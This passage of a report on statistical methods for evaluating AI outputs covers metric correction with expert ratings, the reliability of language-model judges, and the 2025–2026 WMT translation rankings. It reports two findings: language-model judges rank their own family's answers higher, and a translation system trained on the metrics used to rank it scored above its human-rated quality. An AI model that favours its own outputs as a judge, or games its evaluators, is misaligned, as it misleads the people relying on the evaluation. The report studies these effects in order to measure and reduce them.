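In the example with 1,000 outputs, the sensitivity is about 0.97 and the specificity about 0.42. The estimate is (0.80 + 0.42 − 1)/0.39, or 56%, with a standard error of more than 9 points. That is almost twice the standard error of the ratings alone, so the firm would do better to ignore the metric.

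*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an equivalence that explains the problem. If the sensitivity and specificity come from the same rated outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is the earlier formula with a weight of $1/(s+c-1)$. Here that weight is about 2.6, while the best weight is 0.55. A two-point gap in the metric's pass rate, which could easily be due to chance, therefore changes the estimate by five points. As the metric gets closer to guessing, this weight grows and the best weight shrinks towards zero.

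Chen and colleagues compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They took three sets of 414 to 494 votes, used a random 10% to correct the verdicts of two language models, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. With the best weight, the 90% intervals for the share of votes that one model won were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost uninformative. However, an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even the better correction showed no gain here. The two judges were weak. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, and guessing would give 1.

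The Rogan–Gladen formula can also fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged no errors in a batch of conversations. No formula can recover the true error rate from a check that flags nothing. Prediction-powered inference would give such a check a weight of zero and use only the human ratings.

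The formula works much better with an accurate judge and enough labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether points from different reviews of a paper were similar. It estimated the model's sensitivity at 0.87 and specificity at 0.97 from 164 labelled pairs, then applied these estimates to 65,704 other pairs. This assumes that the error rates are the same for all those pairs, which the researchers list as a limitation.

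If the error rates stay the same, an organiser can estimate them once and reuse them for other systems, which saves a lot of rating. Fiedler tested this by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with stored answers in place of expert ratings. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | Prediction-powered, separate labels |
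|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In all four comparisons, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its 95% interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one pair of error rates couldn't fit both models. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead by about nine or ten points. The estimates for both judges used the same split between labelled and unlabelled questions, so a single unlucky draw may explain both overestimates.

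Fiedler recommends estimating $s + c - 1$ separately for each system before sharing labels. A clear difference between systems rules out sharing, but sharing can still be unsafe when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the intervals for that difference included zero, yet the shared correction still resulted in a winner between systems that were practically tied.

### The Redpine evaluation

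*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) reports an October 2026 test that illustrates the correction with a small panel. Two people at Redpine, a Swedish company, evaluated the company's own commercial search service, which gives AI models access to more than 20 million peer-reviewed articles. Claude Opus 5 answered 179 medical questions twice, once with web search alone and once with Redpine added. Each question had an answer key of two to four required claims, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which claims each answer stated.

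By the judge's count, adding Redpine raised the share of required claims by 10.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 14.2. Three experts then labelled both answers to 22 questions, and each expert labelled both answers to six more. They didn't know which answer had used Redpine. After correction with the experts' labels, the gain was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

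The correction moved the estimate in the company's favour, but the corrected interval is four times as wide as the judge's and includes zero. The judge's interval is narrower because it leaves out any error that the judge makes consistently. The two results are compatible because the corrected interval contains 10.0. Dorm and Vesterbacka conclude that the experts confirm the direction of the gain but that its size depends on the judge's estimate. For the full set of questions, even the direction isn't certain, though the corrected interval's lower limit is only just below zero.

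The corrected estimate is also sensitive to the method of correction. On the 22 shared questions, the experts found a gain of 24.9 points and the judge found 29.9, so the judge overstated the gain by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the judge's overall figure would give a gain of 5.0 points. Dorm and Vesterbacka got 15.5 because they also used the extra questions and weighted each question by its chance of selection.

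The weights have a large effect here because the experts labelled only two of the 88 questions, out of 179, on which the judge found no difference between the two answers. Each of the two had to represent 44 questions, so if the experts had changed their verdict on one of two required claims in a single answer to either, the overall estimate would have moved by about 12 points. Dorm and Vesterbacka call the 22 shared questions a random core, but a simple random sample of that size would have included about 11 of the 88, so the selection must have favoured questions where the judge found a difference.

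The experts also disagreed with one another. Their alpha was 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.49 when they also distinguished contradicted claims from missing ones. Before collecting any labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka had set minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 for calling the judge adequate. The judge matched the expert majority on 90% of claims and passed the test by Calderon and colleagues against all three experts, but Dorm and Vesterbacka followed their rule and didn't call it adequate. They deserve credit for this, because without the rule they could have reported only the 90%.

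Correcting the judge's scores can't remove a bias in the questions. A language model wrote every question from a paper in Redpine's collection, and 74 of those papers were behind a paywall. By the judge's count, the gain was 14.6 points on the questions from paywalled papers and 6.7 on the others. The experts reviewed the questions and answer keys, but they couldn't add questions about papers that Redpine lacks. The test therefore shows how much the service helps when it has the right paper, but it doesn't show how often that happens, which a customer also needs to know.

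### Choosing which outputs to rate

The proof that the metric's bias cancels holds only if the rated outputs are chosen at random. Suppose the experts rate only short outputs to save time and accept 75% of them, when they would accept only 50% of the long ones. If the metric passes 80% of both, the bracket in the formula is zero and the corrected estimate stays at 75%, and the organiser could not detect the mistake from the scores. The organiser should draw the outputs with a random number generator and ensure the experts rate all of them, because skipping difficult outputs has the same effect as skipping long ones.

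Selection doesn't have to give every output the same chance, as long as every output has some chance and the organiser knows it. In stratified sampling, the organiser divides the outputs into groups, draws at random within each group, and weights each group's average rating $\bar{y}_h$ by its share $W_h$ of all outputs:

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

In the example with 1,000 outputs, the firm might have experts rate 50 passed and 50 failed outputs to learn more about those the metric failed. The experts would accept about 40% of these 100 outputs. Weighting the passed group by 0.802 and the failed group by 0.198, their shares of the 1,000 outputs, brings the estimate back to 60%.

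This design makes the estimate less precise. The standard error would be about 5.2 points, compared with 4.2 if the firm drew 80 passed and 20 failed outputs, because the experts disagree mainly with the metric's passes and would see fewer of them. Oversampling failed outputs is useful for checking whether the metric is too strict, but a sample close to the true proportions is better for estimating the acceptance rate. A firm that wants both can draw a random sample for the estimate and add interesting cases for diagnosis. It should leave the added cases out of the estimate unless it recorded their chance of selection.

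### Very small panels and shared biases

With few ratings, the organiser can't reliably estimate the best weight or the standard error, and using the same ratings for both makes the result look too precise. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two equally good systems with 20 rated inputs. A test at the 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of cases, but the usual test found one in 7% to 12%. This rate was highest when the metric correlated strongly with the ratings.

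A permutation test kept the rate at about 5%. It works like the shuffling in soft pairwise accuracy, except that it first subtracts the average from the metric's score differences, then reverses the rating and score differences together and recalculates the weight each time. The test assumes that the differences are roughly symmetric around their average, which is worth checking on a plot.

The formulas also ignore differences between experts, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A better metric can't reduce the error these differences add. If five experts each rate 20 of the 100 outputs, and their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises from 4.3 to about 6.2 points.

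Any bias that all the experts share carries over to the corrected estimate, because the method estimates how this panel would have rated all the outputs. If nobody on the panel opens the references, and one output in ten has an invented source that should have ruled it out, the estimate will be up to ten percentage points too high, and the confidence interval won't reflect the error.

Bias in the ratings is harder to notice when the metric causes it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed human raters the automatic judge's verdict, which may have swayed them towards it. When raters are swayed this way, the metric looks more accurate than it is, and its higher correlation with their ratings narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

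## Replacing the metric with a language-model judge

Correcting a metric saves few expert ratings if the metric hardly tracks what the experts value. When the gold labels leave out qualities that matter, the usual remedy is to have a language model judge the outputs in place of a human rater. This language-model judge can pick the better of two outputs, rate one on a scale, or answer yes-or-no questions from a written list of criteria, often called a rubric. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit for a right answer in unexpected words. It is still an automatic metric, so it needs the same checks against experts.

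### From complaints to a prompt

The best raw material is what experts write when they reject an output. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, collected such comments from ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who compared pairs of AI answers to questions about diet and mental health. A psychologist objected that one answer took a couple of vague symptoms and told the reader which condition they probably had. A dietitian thought another answer should have warned a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A judge that only has to decide whether an answer is "accurate" could easily miss both defects. More specific questions make them harder to miss:

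- Does the answer suggest a diagnosis on the basis of vague symptoms?
- If the answer describes a restrictive diet, does it state the main risks for someone with this client's condition?

Each question should cover one defect. The organiser then asks the experts whether they would mark an output down for that defect, and drops the question if they wouldn't.

The prompt gives the judge the task, the output, the criterion and any evidence it needs. For the question about diets, that includes the client's condition. The prompt's wording can change the judge's labels considerably. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had GPT-4.1 label whether later papers had answered 90 research questions in astronomy. When the same prompt ran again, the labels agreed with the first run at a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered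 the kappa to 0.68. Replacing label names such as "answered" with neutral codes, while keeping every definition, lowered it to 0.57. The organiser should keep the label names and the model version the same, along with the instructions.

### Combining the verdicts into a score

Counting the criteria that an output meets is the simplest way to score it, but it can waste information. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on long research reports. For each of 144 tasks, a language model turned a tree of linked Wikipedia topics into about 300 criteria, each met if the report covers a particular relationship between two topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reports. Three experts then rated 72 of the reports, six for each of 12 tasks, from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality.

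A plain count of satisfied criteria had an average Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. A formula that used the same verdicts but balanced the main research directions and rewarded connected chains of knowledge had a correlation of 0.83. Across the three kinds of rating, the final scores had Spearman correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 and Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75.

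These figures are high for such long texts, though each correlation within a task is based on only six reports. If the researchers refined the formula after seeing these ratings, the figures are also somewhat too high. Because the score measures coverage, adding a false claim doesn't lower it, so a buyer would need a separate check for errors.

The organiser can also learn the weights from ratings. The method of Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, needs a description of the task and fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. A language model proposes 17 candidate judges, and a search adds suitable metrics from a library of 48. A regression then gives each candidate $j$ a weight $w_j$ in proportion to the correlation between its scores $x_j$ and the human ratings $y$:

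$$w_j \propto \text{corr}(x_j,\, y)$$

The method keeps the few candidates with the largest weights and refits the regression. Because it uses each candidate's correlation separately, it works even when there are more candidates than ratings. The table shows Kendall correlations with human feedback when Qwen3-32B was the judge.

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain judge | Fitted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
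| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The fitted combination ranked first on every task, but it barely beat an existing metric on chatbot helpfulness, and no method worked well on code completion. Its performance also depends on the judge model. With GPT-4o-mini, its correlation on travel plans was −0.034, while a plain judge reached 0.199.

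### Testing and revising the judge

The organiser should set aside part of the expert ratings for the final test before anyone writes a criterion. If the organiser tests 30 worthless criteria against 80 ratings, the best one would still have an expected correlation of about 0.23 by luck. The organiser can detect this only with ratings that weren't used to choose the criterion, and can run the alternative annotator test on them.

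The organiser starts revising the judge by looking at the development outputs on which it and the experts disagree. The judge may need a clearer criterion, a missing piece of evidence or a different weight. If the organiser edits the judge after seeing the final test results, the new version needs fresh ratings.

### How closely judges match experts

Recent judges apply specific criteria well. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three language models checked 4,052 criteria on research reports. The average kappa was 0.69 between a model and an analyst and 0.62 between two analysts. In *DLawBench* (2026), which covers legal consultations, a panel of models agreed with legal experts at a kappa of 0.85, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.75 to 0.79. That comparison favours the models, because the panel's verdict combines several models' judgments. *LexRubric*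 (2026) reports a lower kappa of 0.59 between a single model and three legal experts. All three results measure how well models apply given criteria, so they don't show that the criteria cover what a client needs.

The number of answer options also affects measured agreement. On 3,695 verdicts from DRBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human-reviewed labels with an F1 of 0.89, averaged over the two possible verdicts. When "partially satisfied" was added as a third option, the average fell to 0.81. Two other judges also scored higher with two options, partly because there are fewer ways to be wrong.

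How closely language-model judges agree with people varies widely by task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models' ratings with human ratings in 20 datasets, a collection called JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on whether answers followed simple instructions but 0.01 on medical safety. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for recipes and about 0.2 for recent translations. The medical safety figure is low partly because models often gave an explanation instead of a rating, and the researchers replaced each missing rating with a random one. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups rated different datasets, so expertise may not be the reason.

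The models in JUDGE-BENCH are now old, and so is the GPT-4 judge that Szymanski and colleagues tested in 2024. That judge agreed with the dietitians on 64% of overall preferences and with the psychologists on 60%, while the experts agreed among themselves 75% and 72% of the time. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement to 68% and 64%. Each field had only 25 questions, and the judge's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 25, so the instruction probably changed the result on one question per field. A score of 16 out of 25 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 45% to 80%, which includes both guessing and the experts' level.

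The written reasons are more useful than the percentages. The judge often failed to mention harmful advice that the experts flagged, and it tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred short answers that a client could follow. Current judges may still favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, found that an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher among eight, although the longer answers may have been better.

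### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Organisers who lack expert ratings sometimes check one language-model judge against another. The astronomy study shows that this can be misleading. Mao and a professional annotation team labelled 90 questions without knowing which system had produced each one, and five language models labelled the same questions.

| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Mao and the professional team | 0.17 |
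| Each of five models and the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Comparing only the two newest models would have made the labels seem fairly reliable. Mao concludes that the labels themselves are too vague, which is plausible. But Mao is not an astronomer, so the human figure measures agreement between a non-expert and professionals, and two specialists might have agreed more.

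Judges can agree because they recognise quality or because they share a mistake. Models with similar training data may all reward the same confident tone, for example. As with experts, averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Suppose judges correlate with one another at $r_{JJ}$ and with a person at $r_{JH}$. The average of $k$ equally good judges then correlates with that person at

$$r_k = \frac{r_{JH}\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r_{JJ}}}$$

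which can never exceed $r_{JH}/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$, however many judges there are. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, provide the figures to work this out. Five models and three people rated 1,182 answers in Indian languages. The last two columns apply the formula to an unlimited number of judges or people.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Many judges and one person | Many people and one person |
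|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

When rating acceptable language, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did. But even an unlimited panel of them would agree with a person less than two people agree with each other. This gap is much smaller for the checkable requirements.

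Clearer criteria can therefore make judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to what experts mean. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the criteria on which five current judges disagreed most, without using any human ratings. On news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their correlation with experts changed by only −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

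Disagreement between model judges is still useful for deciding what experts should review. In *FinResearchBench II*, the analysts also disagreed on 60% of the criteria on which the three models disagreed. If all verdicts were yes or no, the published agreement rates imply that the analysts disagreed on only about 23% of the criteria on which the models agreed.

### Judges that favour their own family

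A judge may also prefer answers from its own model or a related one. This is hard to measure, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may simply be right. Ansari and colleagues therefore kept each answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, they computed

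$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the model's own judge}$$

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figures imply that it gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows how far off each judge is. But the eight can't all be right, because they gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4, and the ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

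Choosing a different model from the same family would help little. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's own answers, but combining it with the 1.22 figure gives separate estimates. A judge ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and those of the other model in its family about 1.2 places higher.

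The obvious safeguards also did little to reduce the bias. It was 1.26 places when judges ranked without written criteria, and revealing the models' names lowered it by only 0.09 places. The judges evidently responded to something in the answers themselves, perhaps their style.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows, using four older families of open models, that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others distorts the measure of self-preference. By that comparison, Qwen favoured itself by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When compared with other judges' support for the same answers, both families favoured their own by 7.6 points. The order of presentation was an even bigger problem in this study, because swapping the two answers changed the result in 55% of comparisons.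 Anyone who uses pairwise judging should run both orders.

Yes-or-no criteria reduce self-preference compared with pairwise choices but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it shifted scores by up to 10 points. Some judges showed the opposite bias. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, wrongly passed its own medical answers less often than those of unrelated models. Using a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference among three frontier judges, but it tested only whether judges gave their own family lower failure rates, which also depend on the quality of the answers.

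The model that writes the criteria can matter too. Claude Opus 4.8 built the tasks and criteria for DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 build new versions of ten tasks, Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to be conclusive, but a buyer would be wise to use models from outside the families being compared, both to write the criteria and to judge the output.

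### Doubts about the human standard

All these tests assume that human ratings are the right standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that researchers have rarely shown this. Their example is SummEval, a set of rated news summaries that many researchers use to test judges. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored fluency, defined as the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5. Later studies asked judges for scores from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries, and one gave no definition of fluency. A high correlation under these conditions doesn't show which quality the people and the judge both measured. They may even share a bias, as Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge.

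The objection is hard to answer for a single overall rating. It is weaker when the judge measures separate, defined qualities, because some of those can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) measures such qualities in mathematical proofs. For conciseness, a model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the score is the original length divided by the shortened length. Readers may disagree about how much conciseness matters, but they can check the deleted text. Two proofs count as equally concise if their scores differ by no more than 10%, and only correct proofs are compared, since an incorrect proof can also be short. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions.

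Another test is to plant defects. Ryan and colleagues have a language model deliberately damage an output and check that its score falls, then reword the original without changing its quality and check that the score stays about the same. Mao gave the astronomy judge papers that belonged to a different question, and the share of questions it labelled as at least taken up by later research fell from 74% to 20%. The judge's labels clearly depended on the evidence, but almost none of the questions with mismatched papers should have received that label.

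These tests don't establish which qualities matter. Petrov and colleagues say that on four of their five measures, neither a high nor a low score is better for every reader, because an expert may want a compressed proof and a student may want every step. The criteria and their weights still have to come from people who will use the output, or from a measured outcome such as correction time.

### When a judge is worth its cost

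Running a judge is cheap. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 judgements, about a fifth of a cent each, though judging long reports costs more. Each legal expert in *LexRubric* cost about $1.50 per output, and experts who read long reports, as in the study by Hwang and colleagues, cost far more. The main expense of a judge is the expert time needed to build and test it.

Suppose a firm regularly compares two systems and needs 200 expert ratings each time, at $25 per rating, or $5,000 in total. Combining the ratings with a simple metric that has a correlation of 0.3 with them saves about 9% (the squared correlation), or $450. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, or $1,800. If the judge costs $3,800 to develop and $40 to run for each comparison, its extra savings over the simple metric cover its cost after three comparisons. With a correlation of 0.4, this would take 13 comparisons.

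For a single purchase, a simple metric and a panel are therefore usually the better choice. They are also better when a program can check what matters, or when an existing metric does as well as a judge, as on chatbot helpfulness in the *AutoMetrics* study. A judge is worth building when the firm evaluates often, the experts agree on what they want, and they complain about things that only a reader can find. Such complaints are common. Han and Kim had a language model search 75 criteria for any that four simple programs could check, and it found none.

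## Rechecking the metric when systems or material change

A language-model judge is worth setting up if it will be used for several comparisons, but only if it keeps agreeing with the experts. The panel tested it on particular systems and material. It can stop agreeing with experts when developers use it to train or select their systems, or when a firm uses it on texts unlike those the panel rated.

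### Goodhart's law and selection on a metric

The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs is enough to cause this, even if nobody cheats.

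Many AI systems now choose their output from a pool of candidates. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system that generates such a pool for each text, then has language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

Suppose a metric score is the sum of an output's true quality and an independent error. Both are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. If a system generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the average gains are

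$$\text{score gain} = c_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad\qquad \text{quality gain} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{score gain}$$

where $c_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With $\sigma_q = 3$ and $\sigma_e = 4$, the metric has a correlation of 0.6 with quality on unselected outputs, and only 9/25 of any gain from selection is real.

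| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Metric error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

Selection improves the outputs here, but it raises the score much more. Suppose System K keeps the highest-scoring of 100 candidates for each text, while System L translates each text once, and L's translations are 6 points better than K's average candidate. K then scores 6.5 points higher than L, although its final output is 1.5 points worse. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the metric would still overrate K relative to L by an average of 8 points per text.

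Quality can also fall if the metric rewards a defect. Suppose one candidate in 50 has a serious defect that adds 20 points to its metric score. A system that generates one candidate produces such an output 2% of the time. With 10 candidates, the chance that at least one has the defect is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. A candidate with the defect will nearly always score highest and be selected. Training on the metric can make the problem worse, since the model may learn to produce the defect routinely.

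### The 2025 WMT ranking

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the systems in the 2025 WMT translation campaign before the human ratings were ready. It used a combined score called AutoRank, which gives the best system a 1. For most language pairs, AutoRank averages three scores from metrics trained to imitate human ratings (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from language models given a judging prompt called GEMBA. The organisers warned that developers had optimised some systems on these same metrics. They had combined several metrics to reduce the problem, but noted that the trained ones tend to give similar results.

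In the WMT25 translation task, automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Tencent, first in every language pair but one. Human annotators then rated about 18 machine systems in each of 16 pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group of machine systems in 14 of those pairs.

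The published rankings can also be used to calculate how often AutoRank put the better-rated of two machine systems ahead. The table leaves out ties and covers four of the language pairs from English.

| Translation into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Its place among 18 machine systems | Best other machine system | Pairs that AutoRank ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | −2.5 | 1st | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −2.7 | 87% |
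| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 18th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94.9 | 84% |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 7th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 74% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | joint 12th | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 40% |

Korean scores are penalty points, so 0 is perfect, while the others run from 0 to 100. Both the metrics and the raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT at the top for Korean, where it was statistically tied with Gemini and the human translation. It also tied for first in Italian, and came second in Chinese and third from Czech into Ukrainian. AutoRank ranked it first in every pair except Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The organisers had scored that pair only with chrF++, a variant of chrF, because they didn't know how reliable the trained metrics were for it. Both chrF++ and the raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT far down the list.

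Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap elsewhere may come from training. Tencent had trained its model to score well on XCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA run with the model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller version of XCOMET and ran GEMBA with two other models, so its metrics were very similar to the ones used in training. Several other systems also fell in the ranking after the human evaluation, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose between candidates.

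This explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require ratings of the same model trained without metrics. It also can't explain the results for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The organisers again used only chrF++, which this time ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while the raters ranked the system fifth among the machine systems. The Maasai results are weak evidence either way, since no system scored above 10 out of 100 and the annotators' scores correlated at only 0.17.

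Raters ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 10 pairs among open models of up to 20 billion parameters, so it was not a poor system. As in the calculation, a good system can still score higher than its quality warrants.

### Output in the wrong language variety

Inflated scores alone can't explain the result for Egyptian Arabic. The raters gave nine machine systems 29 points or more and the other nine less than 4. In pairs with one system from each group, AutoRank ranked the higher-rated system first only 36% of the time. Its top four systems were all in the lower-rated group.

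Kocmi and colleagues point out that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents. Many metrics never receive the name of the target language, so they can't penalise a good translation into the wrong variety. The separate scores from the preliminary ranking fit this account:

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
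| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.8 |
| GEMBA, run on Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| GEMBA, run on GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| Human raters | 3.2 | 77.0 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1. Both language-model judges scored GPT-4.1 higher, perhaps because their prompt named the target language, although one of them was rating its own translations. But they still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 points out of 100, so they evidently didn't penalize it heavily for using the wrong language variety.

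The raters' scores show that the translations failed to meet the request. They shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well readers would understand the text, because many Egyptians read Modern Standard Arabic. Similarly, annotators of Serbian heavily penalised some translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. A researcher who inspected the output suspected that the annotators had underrated two systems, and annotated 40 of the documents again. One of the two still came last of the nine translations compared, but the other did about as well as two systems with much higher official scores. A buyer should therefore decide in advance whether the language variety or script is a requirement, and have someone check it separately from translation quality.

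AutoRank had also determined which systems the annotators would see. For Egyptian Arabic, 19 systems received no human rating, so the final results could not show whether any of them wrote good Egyptian Arabic.

### Changes at WMT in 2026

For the 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) announced that annotators would rate every submitted system unless its output was obviously broken. The organisers would no longer drop systems for low automatic scores or publish an automatic ranking first. To make this affordable, they planned to adjust, as ratings came in, which outputs annotators saw, and to have them rate different systems' translations in contrast with one another. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the findings, presented in Budapest in November, the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

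The 2026 ratings also provide a new test of the metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces the results for eight language pairs. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a metric ranks systems.

| Metric | How it works | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language-model judge, no reference | 0.924 |
| TransRubric | Tencent's language-model judge, no reference | 0.920 |
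| chrF | Character overlap with the reference | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | Trained on human ratings, with reference | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained on human ratings | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Trained on human ratings, no reference | 0.724 |

chrF ranked the systems better than the three trained metrics did. That would be expected if developers had been optimising their systems on xCOMET and similar metrics. However, WMT said that any references would consist of machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and checked. Such references may suit chrF better than independent human translations do, and COMETKiwi22 used none at all. The result is therefore consistent with Goodhart's law but doesn't prove that it was at work.

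Language-model judges did best, but the same thing could happen to them. Tencent's team developed TransRubric to measure progress and guide the development of its models, and the system described by Wu and colleagues uses language-model judges to select its outputs. The more developers use judges in these ways, the less we can infer from a judge's agreement with raters in 2026 about its agreement with them on later systems.

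A score can also change because the organiser runs the judge on another model. In the WMT test, TransRubric ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Tencent's comparison of translation systems averages the scores from two other models, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first overall there when it reasoned before translating, while GEMBA, run on an unrelated model, ranked it fourth on the same benchmarks. The difference may reflect self-preference, which the agreement measured with Gemini can't rule out.

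### Metrics on unfamiliar technical text

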